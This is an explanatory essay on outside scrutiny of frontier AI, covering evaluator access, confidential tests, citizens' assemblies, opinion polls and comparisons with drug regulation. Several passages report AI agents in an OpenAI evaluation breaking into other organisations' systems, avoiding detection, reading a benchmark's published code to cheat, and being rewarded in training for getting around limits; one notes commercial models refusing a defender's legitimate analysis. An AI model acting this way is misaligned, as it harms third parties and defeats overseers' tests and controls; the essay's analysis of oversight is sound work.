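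Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A tester with a public account asks it for help and gets a refusal. That might mean the model lacks the knowledge, or that a safeguard stopped it from answering. A tester with deeper access can switch the safeguard off, or retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing, and ask again. If the model still fails, the tester has much better evidence that it lacks the knowledge, though not proof. The regulator would need internal records to find out whether the company had seen a worrying result last month and launched the model anyway.

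Being able to read a model's reasoning does not make up for being unable to run the model. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning word by word, which few outsiders have done, but they could not prompt the main model in the attack. OpenAI had taken it out of use and told them that its own researchers could not query it either. The investigators could therefore reconstruct what the agents had done, but not test what the same model would do if the stakes were higher. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry would include that question and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

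The wiki researchers worked from edit histories and server logs that anyone could read, with no special access to a model or company records. This was enough to show that something had happened and that OpenAI was probably responsible. With deeper access, they would also have seen the agents' instructions and reasoning.

Outsiders can also say what a company should disclose. In July, Arnold and Llerena collected questions about the Hugging Face attack, several of them from Casper, such as whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before and what prompts it had used. OpenAI's August report answered the first question and described the earlier warnings. Forlini notes that the report left out the exact prompt. The investigators described the instructions only in general terms, so other researchers still cannot repeat the test under the same conditions.

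Companies reasonably worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues respond that evaluators can work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, with legal penalties for leaks. The Hugging Face investigation was conducted on-site. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company continuously, not only during emergencies.

### Tests that cannot be open to all

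Some tests would be dangerous even if every tester were honest. A thorough biology test asks for the steps that make a pathogen more harmful, and whoever marks it needs the correct answers. Anyone who obtained the questions and marking key would have part of the instructions. A cybersecurity test may contain a working attack on software that people still use.

Information can stay dangerous for longer in biology than in cybersecurity. Under coordinated disclosure, a software maker can fix a flaw before the details are published, and OpenAI reported the flaws its models had found to the software's supplier. Nobody can fix human biology that way, so sensitive biological information may need to stay secret for decades. A regulator could reasonably publish most cyber tests after a delay and keep the most sensitive biology tests closed.

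Another reason for secrecy is that models can read what is published about a test. During the July evaluation, some agents read ExploitGym's published paper and code and used them to plan how to cheat. Developers already worried that models might memorise public test questions in training. Models looking up a test's design while taking it is a new problem, and it affects harmless tests as well as dangerous ones.

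Secrecy and restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in concluding that restrictions hurt defenders, and it said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Still, a rule that limited capable models to developers and governments would have slowed Hugging Face more than the attackers.

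Arnold and Llerena argue more broadly for openness, because many of the people best able to analyse the attack worked outside government, including at OpenAI's competitors, and improved one another's questions by arguing in public. The wiki case supports this, because volunteers could extend the search only after two researchers had published their data. By contrast, incident reports submitted to California are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). State legislators can see them, sometimes with parts removed.

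A regulator can publish some details of an incident and restrict others. The names and phrases that let volunteers recognise OpenAI's agents could help website owners check their own logs, and would be of little use to someone planning an attack. Working attack code and instructions for pathogens should go only to vetted specialists. Harder cases include descriptions of how an agent avoided detection, which would help both defenders and attackers.

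### Seven weeks and eleven months

Outside inquiries also have to keep up with the models. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the most capable model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Drafting the EU's Code of Practice took about eleven months, long enough at that rate for about seven models to have held the lead.

Most of the Code sets procedures, so this does not make it obsolete. A duty to have outsiders test a model can also apply to the next model. Specific tests become outdated much faster, as UK AISI found when models solved its hardest cyberattack test the first time it was used. Counting only public models also hides part of the change. OpenAI never released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a ranking of products on sale could not include it.

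Narrower outside work can be much quicker than drafting a code. METR and Redwood agreed on the scope of their inquiry with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report four weeks later, on 26 August. Wiedermann-Möller found new sites within hours. They all had specific questions to answer and did not need parties with competing interests to agree on a text.

METR acknowledges that a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The model might no longer be the most capable by then, but the findings could still be useful. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits, and a developer that repeats the same training could produce the same behaviour in a newer model.

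## Citizens' panels and surveys: what the public is asked and what it answers

The inquiries into the Hugging Face attack could establish much of what OpenAI's agents did, but not whether a company should be free to run such tests. That depends on what people hope to gain from more capable models and how much danger they will accept in return. Companies and governments have asked the public about AI through online votes, discussion forums and opinion polls, but rarely about the most dangerous capabilities.

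### How dangerous, and how much danger is acceptable

Citizens have a stronger claim to decide how much danger is tolerable than to estimate how dangerous a model is. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a blog post from August 2026, applies this distinction to four tasks. It finds assemblies well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials have to act at once, but an assembly could set limits in advance on what they may do.

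OpenAI's on-call staff faced a choice of this kind on 27 June, when they decided not to stop the evaluation. An assembly could have said months earlier that a company must halt any test in which agents reach the internet without permission, even if most of the alarms turn out to be false. The staff would still have had to interpret the alert themselves.

*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to apply them. Philosophers of science have long objected that the two tasks overlap. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

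Model testing has the same problem. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a cyberattack. A regulator that calls a model safe after 20 failures in a row will pass about 12% of such models (0.9²⁰). Requiring 44 failures in a row cuts this to about 1%, but testing takes more than twice as long, which also delays harmless models. The engineer who chooses the number of attempts is therefore judging how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

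Rudner's objection is sound, but it gives citizens more to decide. An assembly could decide how often it would tolerate missing a dangerous model, and specialists could then calculate how many attempts that requires. What citizens hear also affects what they will accept. An assembly that hears only the AI specialists' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 (3%) may well choose stricter limits than one that hears only the superforecasters' 0.38%.

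### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document describing how they should behave. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, tried letting the public supply the principles for such a document. About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

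Polis groups people who vote alike, and in this case it found two groups. The researchers wanted statements that both groups supported, so they used a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

$$C = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

Here *N_g* is the number of people in group *g* who voted on the statement, and *A_g* is the number of them who agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose one group has 900 voters and the other 100. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.80. If 98% of the large group but only half of the small group agrees, it scores about 0.49, even though 93% of all voters agree. A statement therefore can't get a high score from the large group's support alone.

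The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, a statement that the AI should not say racist or sexist things became an instruction to choose the least racist and sexist response. During training, the model revised its answers to fit these instructions. It also used them to compare pairs of answers, and those comparisons guided further training.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced information and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who tried both found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, with the largest differences for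 disability and physical appearance.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reads this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The experiment shows that ordinary people can write principles that work in training. It is weaker evidence that they write better principles than specialists do, because Anthropic's staff could have added a principle about disability themselves. But the staff had given disability less attention, which is a good reason to ask others.

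The method is less useful for deciding acceptable risk, because it keeps only what people agree on. For instance, the two groups split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and the researchers left out the statements on that question. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous but useful model has to take such disagreement into account.

Anthropic did not make the method its normal practice. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. In 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. It reached them within a week, so the number of people to be consulted is no longer much of an obstacle. But Claude users are a poor sample of the people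 Claude might harm, and answering an interviewer gives them no part in the decision.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

OpenAI also began in 2023, with a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, is disappointed with the result and says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

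OpenAI's "collective alignment" study of August 2025 compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained their preferences. OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not.

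OpenAI rejected other changes. For example, participants were more willing than the company to let a model write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the danger of mass political targeting. That may be the right decision, and by explaining it OpenAI did more than the White House did after its consultation on the AI Action Plan. But the decision also shows that the exercise was crowdsourcing, because OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which disagreements should count.

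### Meta's forums and their successor

Meta has given people more chance to discuss the issues by working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs "deliberative polls". A sample of people fills in a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, talks in small groups, puts questions to experts and policymakers, and then fills in the questionnaire again. The organisers can measure how opinions changed, which an ordinary poll cannot do.

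The first forum, in 2022, covered harassment in virtual reality and involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI, including how transparent chatbots should be with users and what data they may keep. Landemore says each had more than 1,000 participants, but Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, puts the combined total at 1,500 people from six countries.

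Siu, who helps run the Stanford lab, reports that participants were open to many uses of AI chatbots as long as users were properly informed. She is certain that deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs. Researchers can use the before-and-after design to test this claim for each forum, although a rise in knowledge does not show that people's new opinions are better.

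It is hard to find evidence that the forums changed Meta's products. Siu, Landemore and Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, all praise it, but none of them names a rule or feature that Meta changed because of it. Siu was responding to press reports about Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, which she took as a reminder that a few people still make such rules in private. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that the guidelines allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after the reporter asked about it, and it is hard to imagine a representative panel approving it.

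In 2025 Stanford announced the successor, an industry-wide forum on AI agents, with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Because several companies take part, no single one controls the agenda, and the results could feed into common standards. However, Siu's list of the first participants did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, three of the most important frontier developers.

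### Taiwan's assembly on online information

Taiwan's government held an assembly in March 2024 that led to a law. Fraudsters were using AI to make false advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments, and the government did not want to respond with censorship. According to Audrey Tang, then minister of digital affairs, the government texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask what should be done, then selected 447 people to match the wider population and had them deliberate online in groups of about ten. AI was meant only to assist the discussion, and a proposal went forward only if its supporters convinced the rest of their group.

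A Taiwanese language model combined the proposals from 44 groups into one package. According to Tang, 85% of the assembly agreed with the package and the other 15% said they could live with it. In July 2024 the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act with support from several parties. The Act requires large advertising platforms to verify and disclose who places and pays for an advertisement, and sets fines for those that do not. Tang says that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

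This is the best case so far of citizens' deliberation affecting a binding rule on AI-related harm, but most of these claims come from the minister responsible. The fall in advertisements followed a law with heavy fines, which might have worked equally well without an assembly. Rose attributes a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust, from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, to Tang's wider reforms. Taiwan also had a change of government and early success against Covid-19 in that period, so the rise is weak evidence of the reforms' effect.

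The subject also suited an assembly unusually well. Almost everyone opposes fraud, and most of the cost of checking advertisers fell on large foreign platforms. With frontier AI, the same people may benefit from a better medical model and be endangered by its other capabilities. The minister who convened the assembly wanted a law, so its members were helping a government do something it already intended.

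Europe's latest exercise was less closely tied to any decision. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states, which ended in November 2026 after three sessions over three months. Its many topics included AI, media literacy and social cohesion. The panel gave Commissioner Virkkunen 23 recommendations, and the Commission promised only that they would inform its work.

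### Three proposals from 2026

Landemore's August essay proposes a worldwide consultation in three stages. In the first, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and would produce a draft statement within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the text. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, argued for citizens chosen by lot, but Landemore now thinks there may be too little time to begin with meetings in person.

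A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), she and Tang proposed an assembly with a narrower purpose. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower development. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries keep racing because none trusts the others to slow down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but any hunter can catch a hare alone, so each gives up on the stag if he expects another to leave.

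Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *q*, it should slow down too when 10*q* > 6, which means when *q* is above 60%. Better assurance could raise *q* past that point. Landemore and Tang want this assurance to come from outside evaluators working inside the companies and from a witness whom all sides trust. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, would not reassure a rival government. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to neither companies nor governments might do better.

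Their argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while the other side slows down is worth 12, because the winner gains lasting dominance, then racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and assurance alone can't change that. President Trump seems to see it this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Even if the situation is a stag hunt, an assembly can say that a slowdown is desirable but would have to rely on the evaluators to find out whether a laboratory in another country is complying.

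The third proposal is narrower still and uses the American government's buying power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions for AI models from texts by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. CAISI (now CAISSI) would test models trained under each constitution and could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, but it would not choose the texts.

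Tang argues more generally that assemblies save time, because 1,000 invited people tend to agree on the same things as 10,000 would, so there is little need for the larger group. Sampling theory partly supports this. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, against 1 point for 10,000. But the formula assumes that people who accept an invitation resemble those who decline, and it doesn't account for an error that everyone picked up from the same briefing. Tang also points out that an assembly leaves out nearly everybody, and wants those people to have other ways to contribute to its discussions.

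### Mandate, briefing, speed and force

Frazier's council has the clearest route to a mandate, because a government can set conditions for what it buys without regulating anything else. But the administration would have to agree to the council or Congress would have to require it. Landemore asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to start her consultation, and governments and the United Nations to take over the later stages. The companies would then be organising a consultation on who should govern them. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them.

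The pace assembly is meant to be independent of companies and governments, which would make it more credible but would also mean that nobody is obliged to listen to it. The first reactions to the call for a slowdown were discouraging. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Campaigners are trying to secure a mandate through the United Nations instead. The Citizens' Track on AI, which wants citizens' deliberation built into international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next UN dialogue on the subject.

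The choice of briefing experts may influence the outcome more than the choice of citizens. Frazier would have AI experts from government and industry compile the council's training materials, and CAISI would play a central role in vetting them. He wrote this in June, before reports that the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Under his plan, people with a stake in the result would teach 100 newcomers for three months, which clearly creates a risk of informational capture. A safer design would let critics of the industry choose some of the experts and publish the materials so that outsiders could correct them.

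In Landemore's first stage, AI models would do much of this work. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person. The models also tended to narrow the range of people's moral views. She proposes having several models check one another and letting people revise the draft later. The mediator that Google DeepMind's researchers tested in Britain gave minority views fair weight, but the groups had about five people each. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

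All three proposals are slow compared with the technology. Landemore's draft would take months and her final assembly years, and Frazier's council would still be in its briefing when the next leading model appeared. The delay matters less for questions of value, because people's views on how much danger is tolerable probably change more slowly than models do, but it matters a great deal for a detailed constitution that stays in place for two years, so Frazier provides for early amendment.

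Only Frazier's proposal would have any legal force, and companies could escape it by giving up the contracts, though he expects few to do so. His council would also be deciding how a model should behave, and the model might not behave that way. OpenAI and Anthropic both had documents of this kind when their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Landemore compares her global text with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. Similar influence is a reasonable aim for a statement of values, but such a statement would not have made OpenAI stop a test in July.

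Older assemblies show how much their influence depends on what the government promises. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a binding referendum in 2018, in which voters removed the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' proposals on climate policy "without filter", but his government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. Both groups deliberated seriously. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns that online participation can attract many people but may not give them real influence unless an institution is committed to acting on the results.

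### What polls ask

Polls are quicker and cheaper than assemblies, and they include people who would never spend a weekend deliberating. But respondents answer without a briefing, and the wording of a question can change the results a lot. Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026 on the pace of AI.

| Poll | Field dates | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
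| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down or stop development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

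The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart and offered similar choices, but their results differ by 22 percentage points. CBS asked only about speed, while Quinnipiac's options included slowing down or stopping until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, which gave people a reason to choose one of those answers. Events between the polls may explain part of the gap, but an official who quoted only one figure would mislead a minister about how firmly people hold this view.

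All five polls still found a majority for going more slowly. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but in three of the four polls that published results by party, more than half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Wiblin adds, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. That question comes closer to measuring how much risk people find acceptable because it mentions a trade-off, but it doesn't specify how much slower development would be.

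None of these questions is about who should be in charge. Rose mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. That is some support for a specialist body, if people see it as independent. A centre whose officials report to the White House may have difficulty being seen that way. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) calls it an open question what kind of regulation people want and from whom, and doubts that polling can settle it.

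The broadest evidence on this point comes from a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Social Europe published the findings in a September 2026 article, which dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another. The article paraphrases the survey question as whether people supported creating an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. A majority did in every country, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

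This is good evidence that people want a regulator, and it was not a reaction to the incidents of 2026, which came later. It is weaker evidence of what kind of regulator they want. As the article describes the question, respondents were not asked to choose between engineers, judges and citizens chosen by lot as the authority's decision-makers, and someone could want both a specialist authority and a citizens' assembly to advise it. Generative AI includes ordinary image and text tools as well as frontier models. Respondents supported governance by national bodies about as much as governance by bodies above the national level.

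The same survey tested how much people's tolerance of job losses from AI depends on the benefits that come with them. It described three situations in which AI replaces workers and asked how strictly governments should regulate it. On average, support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. A regulator could ask about frontier models in the same way, for example by describing one cyberattack risk and varying only whether the model also finds new medicines or writes advertisements.

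## Health, aviation and nuclear power: where the comparisons hold and fail

Medical regulators have long weighed a product's dangers against its benefits, and over the past forty years patients, volunteers and ordinary citizens have influenced how they do it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has also become the model for several proposals to license frontier AI. Aviation uses confidential reports to learn what happens inside companies, and nuclear power uses inspectors who work at the plant.

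### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

In the 1980s Americans with AIDS had few treatments, and joining a clinical trial was often the only way to get a promising new drug. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how patients and their allies changed the way those trials worked.

Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they admitted only people whose test results fell within a set range and who had not taken certain other medicines. Activists knew that some patients lied about their medical history to get into a trial and that others secretly took extra drugs during it. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join one trial because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. His roommate put off treatment so that he would still qualify when a better trial came along. The rules therefore made the data less reliable, and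 researchers could easily miss this because patients had good reason to hide what they were doing.

Activists had to get researchers and regulators to listen before this knowledge could change anything. They began by learning the science. Mark Harrington, a writer who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and his list grew into a 50-page glossary for the protest group ACT UP. A virologist who heard Harrington's first talk to government-funded researchers said he would have punished a medical student for its inaccuracies, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. Activists also presented themselves as the voice of patients, whose cooperation researchers needed to fill their trials. They brought more than 1,000 protesters to the FDA in 1988 and again to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990.

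Most trial participants were middle-class white men. Activists argued that admitting women, drug users and ethnic minorities would be fairer and would also show whether a drug worked for everyone who would take it. Scientists already disagreed about how similar trial patients should be. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get a clear answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the variety that doctors see in practice. Activists backed the pragmatic side and found allies among statisticians and doctors.

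Trials began to admit a wider range of people and let them take other medicines. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversee AIDS drug development, and patient representatives joined the FDA's advisory meetings. Joubert, in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, an encyclopedia entry on Epstein's article, adds that activists helped change the definition of AIDS to reflect conditions that affect women.

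Epstein calls the activists' new position an "advisory jurisdiction", meaning they influenced decisions without controlling them. Their leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one activist said she had represented activists, not people with AIDS. As the leaders learned more and the first drugs disappointed them, some came to prefer the strict trials they had once attacked. Epstein relies heavily on interviews, and in his book *Impure Science* (1996) he acknowledges strong sympathies for the movement. His account is good evidence of how outsiders gained influence, but it does not measure whether the new trials found effective drugs sooner.

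Activists often wanted the FDA to be less cautious. Martin Delaney, who led the San Francisco group Project Inform, had earlier joined a drug trial that cured his hepatitis but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of such side effects, but Delaney thought the treatment had been worth it, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. He wanted patients, not doctors, to decide which risks to take. This argument is strong when the person who takes the drug bears nearly all the risk, but much weaker for a frontier model, because a customer who accepts the danger may expose people who never agreed to it.

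Activists also tried to do without the regulator. "Buyers' clubs" imported unproven treatments for their members, and in 1989 Project Inform ran an unauthorised trial of a drug called Compound Q, in which at least one participant died. The clubs could not find out which drugs worked or make manufacturers develop better ones. By the late 1980s activists had turned their attention to the government's research programme, because faster approval was of little use if there were few good drugs to approve.

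### Patients' reports of side effects

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will be harmed (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Regulators therefore collect reports after the drug goes on sale. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. At first it took reports only from professionals, and it opened to patients nationally in 2005.

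*Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a comparison of Yellow Card reports from 5,180 patients and 20,949 health professionals over the next two years. Patients typically listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail. A similar proportion of each group's reports concerned serious reactions. The two groups also reported different drugs and reactions. According to a literature review cited in *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports.

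Adding patients' reports to professionals' reports also produces more signals of possible new side effects, according to *Comparison of Patient Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Systems in Nine Selected Countries*. But most reactions still go unreported. *Severity and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites one systematic review that put the reporting rate at only 6%, and other estimates of 9% to 15%.

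Regulators have a way to get useful information from such incomplete data. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all the others:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention a particular reaction, and *b* is the number that do not; *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose 20 of 200 reports on a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 250 of 10,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 10% and 2.5%, so the ratio is 4. That gives specialists a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver. They can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people took the drug, which is useful because AI incident databases usually lack comparable figures on use.

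An AI regulator could use the same ratio to see whether one model attracts unusually many reports of, for example, dangerous medical advice. Reports would have to include the model's version, which most existing forms for reporting AI flaws leave out. Publicity can also distort the ratio, because people who read about a fault are more likely to report it. A model that produced every fault twice as often as its competitors would still have a ratio of 1 for each, because its mix of complaints would be the same.

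### Volunteers who sort trial reports

Unlike patients, who contribute experience that officials lack, the volunteers of Cochrane Crowd contribute mainly time. Cochrane is an international non-profit that combines the results of many trials to judge whether treatments work, and finding those trials takes a lot of reading. Its volunteer community had 22,000 people in 170 countries, according to *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews* (Noel-Storr, Gartlehner and colleagues, 2022).

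*Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials* describes how records that a medical database has already labelled as trials go straight into Cochrane's register, while a program discards records with less than a 10% chance of being trials. Volunteers then classify the doubtful records that remain. According to *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review*, they need no medical background but must complete a training module for each task. Usually three or four people classify each record independently, and a formula combines their answers.

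On this standard task, a 2021 evaluation found that the crowd identified about 99% of trials. The crowd did worse on a harder task. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review of computer-based training for anxious people, the crowd and the reviewers each screened the same 10,198 records. The volunteers marked 695 as possibly relevant, including 109 (89%) of the 123 studies that the reviewers finally judged eligible. The review reports that the crowd correctly rejected 96% of irrelevant records, but the figure is about 94% when measured against the reviewers' final list.

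The 14 missed studies suggest that the volunteers often made the same mistake. If three people each independently reject one eligible record in ten, all three will reject only one in 1,000. The reviewers attribute the result to eligible studies being harder to recognise than ordinary trials and to a training module with only five practice records. Adding practice records would probably have helped more than adding volunteers.

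An AI regulator could use a trained crowd in this way to sort a backlog of incident reports, except those containing dangerous instructions or private data, which would have to stay with staff. The regulator would have to keep checking a sample of the reports the crowd rejected, because one missed report could be the only warning of a serious hazard.

Systematic reviews suggest that sorting is a typical use of crowds in health research. *Crowdsourcing: Harnessing the Masses to Advance Health and Medicine* (Ranard et al., 2014) covered 21 studies involving more than 136,000 people. *Mapping of Crowdsourcing in Health* (Créquit et al., 2018) covered 202 studies. About half of these used crowds to process data and about a third to answer surveys, while only about 6% used them to solve problems. Only nine were randomised trials, and many gave few details about who took part. The literature therefore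 supports using crowds for small, well-defined jobs, but offers little evidence on whether they can design a policy.

### NICE's Citizens Council

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. Its committees can estimate how much healthy life a drug adds per pound, but they cannot determine from evidence about the drug whether a year of life should count for more if the patient is young or very ill. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 people, recruited to reflect the population, to advise on such questions.

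Council members heard experts and debated for two or three days at a time. They advised on general principles rather than individual drugs. For example, they advised that NICE should not value one age group's health above another's, though a committee could consider age when it affected how well a treatment worked. Committees could apply this advice to drugs developed later, and an AI regulator could apply similar principles to future models.

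NICE did not always follow the council. In 2006 most members supported some form of the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger even at great cost. NICE declined, explaining that money spent on one patient is not available for other, unidentified patients. NICE later replaced the council with occasional public discussions.

An established institution made the decisions in each of these health cases. The FDA could refuse a drug, drug-safety officials could investigate a cluster of reports, and Cochrane and NICE had specialists to use what outsiders gave them. Outside expertise succeeded here as a supplement, but these cases provide little evidence of what outsiders could achieve if nobody had a duty to act on their contributions.

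### An FDA for AI?

Frontier AI has no regulator with powers like the FDA's. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain capability level, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an agency like the FDA.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether that would work. Daniel Carpenter is a leading historian of the FDA. He and Carson Ezell describe the FDA's system as "approval regulation": the regulator makes a company test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. For a new drug, the process runs roughly as follows:

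1. The company tests the drug on animals, then registers it with the FDA before testing it on people.
2. Small trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Larger trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients.
3. The company submits the results and its manufacturing data in a very large file.
4. The FDA approves or refuses the drug, and reviews what its label will say.
5. After approval, the FDA can require further studies, monitor side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

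The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they need the results to get approval. Even a company that already sells successful drugs has reason to cooperate, since much of its future profit depends on drugs the FDA has yet to review.

Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits this system badly. A drug is a particular molecule, but many people can alter an AI model after its developer has finished with it, by training it further or connecting it to other software. This makes it hard to say when a model has become a new product that needs a new approval. The company that deploys a model often did not build it, and may lack the information needed to test it properly.

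Regulators know less about the possible harms of frontier AI than about those of drugs. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how often it occurs. The economist Frank Knight described a harder situation in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with frontier AI, even the list is incomplete. They compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and testers of AI models can similarly overlook a danger nobody has imagined.

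AI risks can also spread. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but thieves can copy a dangerous model, and a developer in another country can build a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before a large training run as well as before launch. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so an agency that reviewed only finished products would have had no reason to examine it.

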